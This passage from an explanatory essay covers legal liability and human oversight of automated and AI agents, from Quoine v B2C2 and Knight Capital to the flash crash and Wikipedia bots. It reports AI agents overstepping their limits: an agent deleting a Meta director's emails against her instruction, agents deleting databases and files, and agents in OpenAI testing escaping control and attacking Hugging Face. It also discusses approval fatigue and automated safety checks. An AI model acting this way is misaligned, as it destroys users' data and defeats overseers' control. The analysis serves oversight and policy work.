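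The majority asked whether, at any point from writing the program until the trades, Boonen knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept a price of 10 bitcoin, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. They found that neither was the case. They also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the contracts. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract by four votes to one.

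Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He thought the court should ask how a reasonable trader would have reacted on learning what had happened. Such a trader would have recognized a fundamental error at once, so Mance would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades.

Mance's approach would be easier to apply to an AI agent. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to "sell the old stock for a good price", and the agent accepts an offer 250 times the usual amount because a buyer has misplaced a decimal point. The shop owner never set a price, and the model's developer has never heard of the shop. The majority's test depends on the intentions of a programmer who anticipated this kind of sale, and there may be no such person. Under Mance's approach, a court could still ask what a reasonable shopkeeper would have thought of the offer. The court might also have better evidence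 than was available about B2C2's program, if the agent had written in its working notes that the price looked like an error and then accepted the offer anyway.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 that also shifts responsibility away from the programmer. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

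Under that rule, the two customers in the Quoine case could have made a good argument that nobody expects to pay 250 times the market rate. They would still have had to show what B2C2 should have known, and the rule does not fully settle whether to judge that before the trade or in hindsight. A model law has no force until a country enacts it.

### "The AI did it" as a defence

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. A Canadian tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this idea and ordered Air Canada to pay, much as Heckman and Wobbrock would have expected.

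California has since made this law. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out Nissenbaum's third barrier, blaming the computer, at least in court.

The statute does much less about the responsibility gap, because it does not decide which person or company is liable. A defendant can still present evidence that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was at fault. If PocketOS sued under California law, for example, Cursor could not simply blame the agent, but it could blame Railway for not asking for confirmation. Railway could in turn point to the token in PocketOS's files.

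### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and the testing that led to it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state bases its case on two broad areas of law: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares.

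The state accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments inadequately and misleading the public about safety. It does not need to show that someone at the company planned the July attack. Like the reply to Matthias, the state's case locates the fault in the decision to run risky tests without enough protection, whatever the agents did next. According to Xinhua, the state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If the state proves this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

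OpenAI has objected that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). This would be a weak defence in a negligence case, because a whole industry's practice can be unreasonable, but California is not suing for negligence. The objection may still be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue. It also somewhat resembles Nissenbaum's second barrier, in which a known and widespread fault is treated as nobody's in particular.

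California is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the return of improperly obtained money, and penalties. The penalties could be up to $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be up to $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The total could be far larger if the court counted, for example, each customer whom a false statement misled. The penalties would not compensate Hugging Face, which would need to bring its own claim. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, so the case shows how older laws might apply to AI agents but not how well they work.

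### Products, insurers and proof

Some newer rules and proposals would help victims who cannot prove carelessness. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, which avoids the uncertainty Heckman and Wobbrock described in US law. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely.

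The directive covers injuries to people and some damage to private property and data, but not business data. A family could therefore have a claim if an agent destroyed its photographs, but a company in PocketOS's position could not. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but it dropped the proposal in 2025. In the United States, two senators introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers.

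Insurers have revived part of Karnow's idea. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, audits AI agents against a safety standard and connects the results to insurance. Karnow expected his scheme to enforce itself because websites would turn away uncertified agents, but most websites do not.

| Rule or proposal | Gap it closes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Whether programs can form a contract with no person involved | What to do when an agent agrees to absurd terms |
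| *Quoine v B2C2* | Whose knowledge counts when a deterministic program trades | Whose knowledge counts when no programmer chose the response |
| UNCITRAL Model Law | Whose action it is, and when the other side may not rely on a surprising one | Harm to people outside the contract |
| California's AB 316 | The excuse that the AI acted autonomously | Causation, foreseeability and how to divide fault |
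| EU Product Liability Directive | Proof of carelessness, and some difficulties in proving a defect | Business data and purely financial losses |
| Karnow's Registry | Proof of fault and proximate cause | People outside the scheme, and an explanation of what went wrong |

### How much of the problem is new

People have long lost money and been unable to find anyone who would pay them back or explain what happened. Nissenbaum described this problem for ordinary software, and neither she nor Shneiderman thought it was acceptable to blame the machine.

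Most of what makes responsibility hard to assign also predates AI agents, including many contributors, restrictive licences and the convenient claim that errors are unavoidable. A newer problem is that an agent may make a decision that neither its developer nor its user chose or specifically anticipated. Karnow and Matthias predicted this, but their predictions do not show that courts will be unable to cope. The clearest difficulty so far is in cases like *Quoine*, where the legal result depends on what somebody knew.

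A single model can now serve thousands of businesses, so one developer may face many similar claims, and more companies may stand between the developer and the person who suffers the loss. There is little evidence about the effects of this scale, because few courts have ruled on harm from AI agents and private settlements are hard for outsiders to count. Trading firms have specific duties to control their algorithms, but most businesses that use AI agents have no comparable rules.

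The general rule that the user or maker answers for a program still works, and AB 316 strengthens it. Deciding which of several companies is liable is harder, because a court needs to know what the agent read, which tools it called and who set its permissions. The companies that might be liable usually hold those records. Derek Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigators. The EU directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, but that helps only if the agent's operator kept a record.

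## Automated actions too fast for a person to stop

Courts deal with an agent's mistake after the damage is done. Many companies hope that someone watching the agent will stop the mistake partway through. That person has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to stop, and then stop it, while the harm keeps growing:

harm ≈ rate of harm × (time to notice + time to understand + time to stop)

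In the half hour it takes a colleague to step in, a program that sends a thousand wrong orders a second will send 1.8 million, compared with about three from a clerk who sends one every ten minutes.

Automated actions can be too fast for a person to stop even when someone is supervising them. In September 2009 the US broker Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million, after a smaller broker that traded through it had gone far beyond its credit limits. The exchange sent alerts during the day, but Southwest could not respond in time and the trading continued until the day ended. By contrast, the agent that reportedly deleted a television show's entire edit was running unsupervised, according to Tom's Hardware, so a person watching it might have been enough to stop it.

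### The Market Access Rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stockbrokers, described the Southwest case in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a proposal it published that January. It also worked out what a faster failure could do. Suppose a faulty program places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes:

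1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

That figure is the value of the orders, not the loss, but a broker might have to pay for all of them. The SEC concluded that orders must be checked before they reach the exchange, and it adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010, six months after the flash crash.

The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have pre-trade controls. These must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits and orders that appear to be mistakes. With few exceptions, the broker must run the controls itself, even when the orders come from a customer. The broker must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The rule also ended "naked access", in which brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange without any checks.

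### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
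2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled a customer's order. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and the eighth server kept Power Peg.
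5. On 1 August orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it went on sending orders to the market after it had already bought or sold everything the customer wanted.

Knight had a chance to catch the error before trading opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

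When the market opened, senior staff quickly noticed a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. But trades from several sources ended up in that account, so they could not tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and the screen fell behind when trading was heavy.

Technicians then tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. The old Power Peg code was still on those servers, so incoming orders now started it there too.

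In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders and more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others, and would have to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

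Knight settled with the SEC for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

### What a limit would have saved

Knight's $460 million loss averages about $10.2 million for each of the 45 minutes. Its unwanted positions grew much faster, by about $148 million a minute, and reached $6.65 billion. Knight eventually lost about 7% of that amount. The table estimates what would have happened if software had stopped all orders once the positions reached a certain size, assuming that they grew steadily and that Knight still lost 7% of their value.

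| Limit on total positions | Time until trading stops | Estimated loss | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under 1 second | $0.14 million | Almost $460 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million | $453 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million | $391 million |

The growth was probably not steady, since removing the new code made things worse. Smaller positions are usually easier to sell without moving the price, so the losses under the lower limits might have been even smaller.

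Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the positions built up, but no software enforced it. A limit for the whole firm would have had to be far higher to avoid blocking Knight's ordinary business, but even a $1 billion limit would have prevented about 85% of the loss.

The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. Such a control could have caught the error within the first few surplus orders, even if no one knew what Power Peg was.

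### Why the rule did not prevent the loss

The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight for about a year. It required controls "reasonably designed" to prevent erroneous orders, but each broker had to find the gaps in its own systems. Knight's compliance staff listed their existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

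Most of Knight's checks applied before orders reached SMARS, where one order could turn into thousands. One control limited the prices of the orders SMARS sent out, but it did not cover orders for the opening auction received before the market opened, such as the 212. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC accepted that this wording was an unintentional mistake.

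Knight had already had a less costly warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million. It had run a weekend test of its emergency systems, and one trading desk was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday. Knight changed that desk's system afterward but did not examine whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

The SEC (2013) brought its first case under the rule against Knight. Knight had already lost about 38 times the amount of the penalty, so a larger fine would probably have added little. An outside inspection of SMARS before August 2012 might have done more.

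The EU's later requirements are more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers investment firms that use trading algorithms, and the text the European Commission adopted in 2016 addresses most of what went wrong at Knight.

| Failure at Knight | EU requirement |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the technician's work | A person chosen by senior management must review every material change to live systems beforehand |
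| Nobody retested Power Peg | Firms must test new or substantially updated algorithms away from live trading |
| Power Peg repeated its orders without limit | After a set number of repeated executions, the system must shut off until a designated employee restarts it |
| Staff did not read the warning emails | Monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds |
| Staff could not find the source of the trades | Firms must be able to identify the algorithm behind every order |
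| Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect | Firms must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders |

The kill switch cannot undo completed trades, and Knight had already made millions. The automatic shut-off would probably have helped more, because it does not depend on a person understanding the problem first.

Firms can still have poor controls even when the rules are specific. In 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, reviewed pre-trade controls with national regulators. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had such controls, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

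### Delegated authority or a software fault

Knight's failure was a software fault, so it falls outside what Chan and colleagues mean by harm from agency. Power Peg did not pursue a goal in any interesting sense or choose its methods, and copying the new code to one more server would have prevented the failure.

The defective code had been on Knight's servers since 2005, but it cost nothing until it could commit the firm's money without anyone's approval. ESMA's definition of a trading algorithm focuses on this kind of delegation. It covers any computerised rules that autonomously set at least one feature of an order, such as its timing or quantity, including rules that automatically split large orders. The definition still applies if a trader approves each order at the end. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly argues that autonomy can be a deliberate choice by developers, separate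 from a system's capabilities, and Knight chose to let SMARS trade without an enforced limit.

In December 2005, a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen but mistyped the order and offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. No software fault or autonomous program was involved, but the SEC pointed out that an automatic price check would have stopped the order. A limit on what a system may do works whatever the cause of the mistake. Knight is therefore a good precedent for giving software authority without enforced limits, though it offers little evidence about how an AI agent comes to choose a harmful action.

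But Knight may make containment look too easy. Power Peg repeated the same action, which a simple counter could detect, whereas an AI agent can change its approach, as some agents in Kaya and colleagues' experiment did when the database refused their first command.

### How often people review and interrupt AI agents

Most of the available figures come from Anthropic and cover one product, Claude Code, used mainly for programming. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the agent typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each user message set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

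Users can approve each action beforehand or interrupt the agent while it works. As they gain experience, they approve less and interrupt more. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who have run 750 sessions. New users interrupt 5% of its stretches of work, and experienced users interrupt about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with experienced users stepping in when something goes wrong. That only works if the user can step in before the harm is done. The interruption rate doesn't measure how often people prevent harm, because the most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to supply missing technical information or corrections. Most mistakes may be fixable afterwards. In a separate sample of actions by agents that Anthropic's business customers run, only 0.8% appeared irreversible,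 though a language model made that judgement.

Requiring a person to approve every action is less safe than it sounds, because people get used to clicking "yes". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also asked 1,053 paid testers to approve a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

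The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for its own alternative. The decline over a session is still plausible, and it resembles how Knight's staff had learned to ignore its emails. People may be better at reviewing larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time.

Anthropic's alternative is an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. The check stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. In August 2026, it replaced manual approval as the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's plans. At Anthropic, the check caught an agent that was about to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs.

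Like a pre-trade control, the check acts before any damage is done, but it has to judge what a command would do and whether the user wanted it, rather than compare an order with a number. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Cursor offers a similar mode, in which only about 7% of chats stop to ask the user for input.

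### An inbox that its owner could not save

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main email account. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a less important inbox, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). This time it began deleting emails without asking.

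Yue saw what was happening and tried repeatedly to stop it. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying she could not do so from her phone and had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". TechBriefly reports that she lost more than 200 emails.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during "context compaction", in which the software shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue working. No separate software enforced her instruction, a weakness it shared with Knight's $2 million limit.

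Yue understood the problem but had no quick way to stop it, while Knight's staff noticed the problem but did not understand it. Other cases leave even less time. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an allegation that Claude Code deleted a developer's files at that speed, or about 466 files a second. If the rate was steady, stopping the agent within ten seconds would have saved about 90% of them. PocketOS's founder had no chance to stop the deletion partway, because a single request deleted the whole database.

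### Is the speed problem new?

Lost money, files and emails are familiar harms, and the basic mechanism behind them is also old. The SEC described it in 2010, with a worked example and a remedy, and Knight's loss two years later closely matched that description. A newer complication is that Yue set her limit, and apparently first tried to stop the agent, by sending messages to the model she was trying to control. Knight's staff could not work out what to switch off, but stopping SMARS did not depend on it following a message.

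None of these incidents with AI agents cost anything close to the $460 million that Knight lost in 2012. But a firm needed access to an exchange and a lot of capital to lose money that fast, whereas almost anyone can now give an agent control of a mailbox or a database. Accidents of this kind are probably smaller and more common than in 2012, though nobody seems to have counted them.

The best remedy is still an automatic limit that takes effect before the action. Such limits are easier to write for share orders, because every order has a value in money. A limit of twenty deletions an hour would have saved most of Yue's emails but would have allowed the one request that deleted PocketOS's database. Delaying deletions, as Railway now does, is a better defence in that case because it gives the owner time to notice.

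## Harms from many automated agents acting on one another

A limit on orders or deletions restrains one agent at a time, so it may do little against interaction harms, in which each program follows its own rules but their combined actions do damage. Engineers could inspect every program involved in such a harm and find nothing broken. Knight's router, by contrast, was faulty, and an engineer who inspected it could have found the leftover code.

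### A book about flies for $23.7 million

In the spring of 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on how flies develop. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, and the cheaper of these cost $1,730,045.91.

Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he kept reloading the page until he saw the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If B is bordeebook's price, one daily cycle gives:

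new B = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × B ≈ 1.2684 × B

Both prices therefore rose by about 26.8% a day, doubling roughly every three days. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives bordeebook's price on the first day as $2,198,177.95, and readers can check the formula by starting from that figure.

| Cycles after the first sighting | Calculated price | Price that Eisen saw |
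|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,788,233 | "nearly $2.8 million" |
| 2 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 |

After ten cycles the formula is off by $41, which is small enough to come from rounding in the two factors.

Both rules are understandable. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen's best guess was that bordeebook didn't own the book and charged 27% more so that it could buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one. Prices rose because the product of the two factors was greater than 1. If both sellers had used 0.9983, the product would have been about 0.9966 and prices would have slowly fallen.

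The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Under the same rules, the price would have taken about 51 days to return to its peak. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the climb much earlier, even though neither seller could see the other's rule.

Nobody seems to have bought the book at these prices, so the case shows how harm from interacting agents can start but gives very little evidence of how serious it can become.

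### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The most expensive early example involved far more programs, and those who have studied it still disagree about its cause. It began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. A fund called SPY follows the same index and trades like a share. Traders called arbitrageurs buy whichever of the two is cheaper and sell the other, which normally keeps their prices moving together.

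Markets were already nervous that day about government debt in Europe. By early afternoon, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion to about $2.65 billion. Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their account on 30 September 2010. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports the sequence they found, in New York time:

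1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion, apparently to protect its shares against a fall. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that had changed hands in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and avoid holding much, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold some 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in all.
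3. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the fast traders bought and resold more than 27,000 contracts, largely to one another, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. Prices fell another 1.7%, and offers to buy dwindled to $58 million.
5. At 2:45:28 software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to rise.

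The fund's rule tied its sales to trading volume, on the assumption that higher volume meant the market could absorb more. But a contract that passes back and forth ten times adds ten trades to the volume without adding a buyer who wants to keep it. Nine percent of 27,000 is 2,430 contracts, about twelve times what the fast traders added to their holdings in those seconds. The same fund manager had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, partly by hand, over five hours.

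Trading in some individual shares broke down just as the E-mini was recovering. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong or something terrible had happened. This was a sensible precaution for any one firm, but when many firms stopped at once, some shares had almost no buyers left. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. The one-cent price came from a placeholder offer. Some firms had to keep offers posted at all times, and they met the requirement with prices at which they never expected to trade.

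After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, Finra, cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices more than 60% away from their level at 2:40. A sale at half price still stood, and the seller bore the loss. Traders complained that they could not tell in advance which trades would be cancelled, which gave them another reason to stop buying when prices were falling.

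The lesson from Knight is that a firm can limit its own loss by halting its program, but these automatic shutdowns also withdraw offers that other people's programs may depend on.

### Explanations of the crash

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used the exchange's record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides, which outside researchers usually lack. They sorted the accounts by behaviour on the first three days, then examined what the same accounts did on the day of the crash. They classed accounts that traded a great deal but never held much for long as intermediaries, and the most active of those as high-frequency traders.

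In the later *Journal of Finance* version, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the high-frequency traders' pattern did not change when prices fell. Intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. According to the regulators, long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, and long-term buyers bought about 50,000. Since intermediaries held so few, most of the other 30,000 presumably went to arbitrageurs, who sold SPY or shares at the same time and so spread the fall to the stock market.

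In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but did make it worse. These traders tend to take the last few contracts available at a given price just before the price moves. On a calm day, this does little more than speed up small price changes by a few milliseconds. When everyone is selling, the same practice pushes the price down faster. The programs' normal behavior became harmful because market conditions had changed, which is close to a definition of an interaction harm.

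Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen put more weight on the arbitrageurs. In *The Flash Crash*, they offer what they call "suggestive evidence" that the link between markets broke before the crash. Once arbitrage stopped, the fund could sell only to those trading the E-mini, and no longer reached buyers of SPY and the underlying shares. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, a summary for the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, Yueshen writes that the stocks whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. He estimates that the breakdown cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of what it set out to sell, which would make the firm often blamed for the crash one of its larger victims.

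Five years after the crash, the US regulator CFTC (2015) alleged that spoofing by Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London, had contributed to the conditions that led to it. Spoofing means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept, so that other traders see more supply or demand than there is. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) records that he also admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on several days, including 6 May, and that a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he had faced up to 380 years in prison but received one year of home detention, largely because he had helped prosecutors with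 other cases.

The admission leaves open whether the order imbalance led to the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this using every order in the E-mini market, including those that nobody accepted, timed to the millisecond. They found a heavy surplus of sell orders in the hour before the crash, of the kind Sarao would have produced. But these orders were priced well above the market, and on the days they examined, surpluses that far from the current price had almost no relationship to later price movements. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and think that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen such a result. Their data is consistent with the regulators' original account of a large, badly timed sale on a day when traders were nervous.

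This conclusion is tentative because nobody can rerun the afternoon's trading and the firms' programs are secret. If some programs looked for surpluses of sell orders far from the current price and stopped buying when they found them, Sarao's orders could still have contributed to the crash.

Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the five-second pause, which regulators had praised, explains the recovery in prices. Reports of SPY trades reached the market later and later as prices fell. Shortly after the pause, the delay passed 90 seconds and the late trades began to be labeled as late. Prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were old. The researchers call this idea preliminary, and the pause may still have been necessary.

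As far as the published data allow a judgment, I think the fund's sale is the best-supported trigger.

 None of these accounts requires a broken program, and apart from Sarao's spoofing none requires anyone to have broken a rule.

### Circuit breakers, and their test in August 2015

The five-second pause was a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move too far too fast. This one takes effect when a chain of automatic sell orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completes none of them. Trading then restarts with an auction that sets a single price. This gives slower traders a chance to place orders before the fast ones can trade again.

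The US also had circuit breakers for the whole stock market in 2010, but the fall was too small to trigger them. In June that year, exchanges began halting trading in individual shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. A scheme called "limit up-limit down" later replaced this. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes how it works. For large companies, trades normally have to stay within 5% of the average price over the last five minutes, or within 10% during the first 15 minutes of the trading day. If the best offers stay at the edge of that band for more than 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for at least five minutes.

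Both kinds of rule were tested on Monday 24 August 2015. The E-mini fell by its 5% limit before the stock market opened, and heavy selling followed at 9:30. The worst trouble was in exchange-traded funds, which, like SPY, hold a basket of investments and trade like a share. Of 1,569 such funds, 302 had price moves large enough to trigger a trading pause. Gerig and Murphy attribute this to a surge in trading and a shortage of standing offers. Funds that usually moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times more likely to be paused than those that moved with it least.

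InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 trading halts on August 24, including 1,058 in 327 exchange-traded products. Those products averaged more than three halts each, so a single pause often did not settle the price. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange had not opened yet, which probably contributed by making it hard to value funds that held them. This can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, although all of those shares had opened on time.

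The market-wide breaker is meant to stop all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, but it did not trigger because the official index included out-of-date prices. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the summary of an SEC research note, shows that SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, fell by as much as 7.8% while the index fell by 5.2%. The index used prices from each share's home exchange. By 9:35 the New York exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, and the index still counted the others at Friday's closing price.

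About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt that day, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts. Still, the day exposed a weakness in halting securities one at a time. Halting a fund cuts the link between the fund and the shares it holds, and Menkveld and Yueshen had found a similar broken link at the start of the 2010 crash.

### Wikipedia's bots

Stock exchanges are unusual in that every message has money at stake. Wikipedia has had many bots for most of its history. They fix links, revert vandalism and update categories, and they have no reason to compete.

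*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted how often Wikipedia bots undid one another's edits in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. On English Wikipedia, each bot undid other bots' edits 105 times on average over the decade, while each person undid other people's edits 3 times on average. Many of the clashes involved links between language editions. For example, if one bot links the English article on a town to the German article on the same town, and another links it to the German article on the surrounding district, each will keep replacing the other's link, possibly for years, because neither can detect the conflict.

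Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker replied the same year in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They repeated and extended the analysis, and read the edits and the notes that bots leave with them. They found that the overwhelming majority of apparent fights were routine maintenance. For example, when editors rename an article, bots update the old titles that redirect to it. If the editors later change the name back, a bot restores the earlier redirects. This counts as a conflict when conflicts are measured by undone edits, even though each bot's edit was correct when it was made.

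This seems a decisive objection to the word "fight". A high count of undone edits was never good evidence of a high rate of conflict, because bots make far more edits than people do. Harmful loops could still occur on Wikipedia, but undone edits are a poor measure of them. The same caution applies to logs of AI agents, where two agents that keep changing the same file might be in conflict or simply doing their jobs.

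Wikipedia's rules may also help to explain why real conflicts were rare. On the English edition, anyone who wants to run a bot normally has to get approval first:

1. The operator posts a public request that describes the task, how often the bot will run and how fast it will edit.
2. Other editors comment, and members of a volunteer Bot Approvals Group check that the task is useful and that the community wants it.
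3. The group usually allows a short trial, limited to a certain number of edits or days, and inspects the results.
4. If it approves the bot, the approval covers that task only. A new task needs a new request.

Wikipedia administrators can block a bot that misbehaves, and its operator has to answer questions about it. The group that approves bots examines them one at a time, so it could miss a harmful combination, just as a check of either Amazon seller's pricing program alone would have. But its members know many of the other bots, every edit is public, and anyone can restore an earlier version of a page. A trader who sold Accenture shares for a cent could not reverse the sale alone and had to hope that the exchange would cancel it.

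### Experiments with groups of AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures by what the agents are trying to do. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other or people nearby. In collusion, agents cooperate when people wanted them to compete, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high. The report also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including networks that spread errors and feedback that destabilises a whole system.

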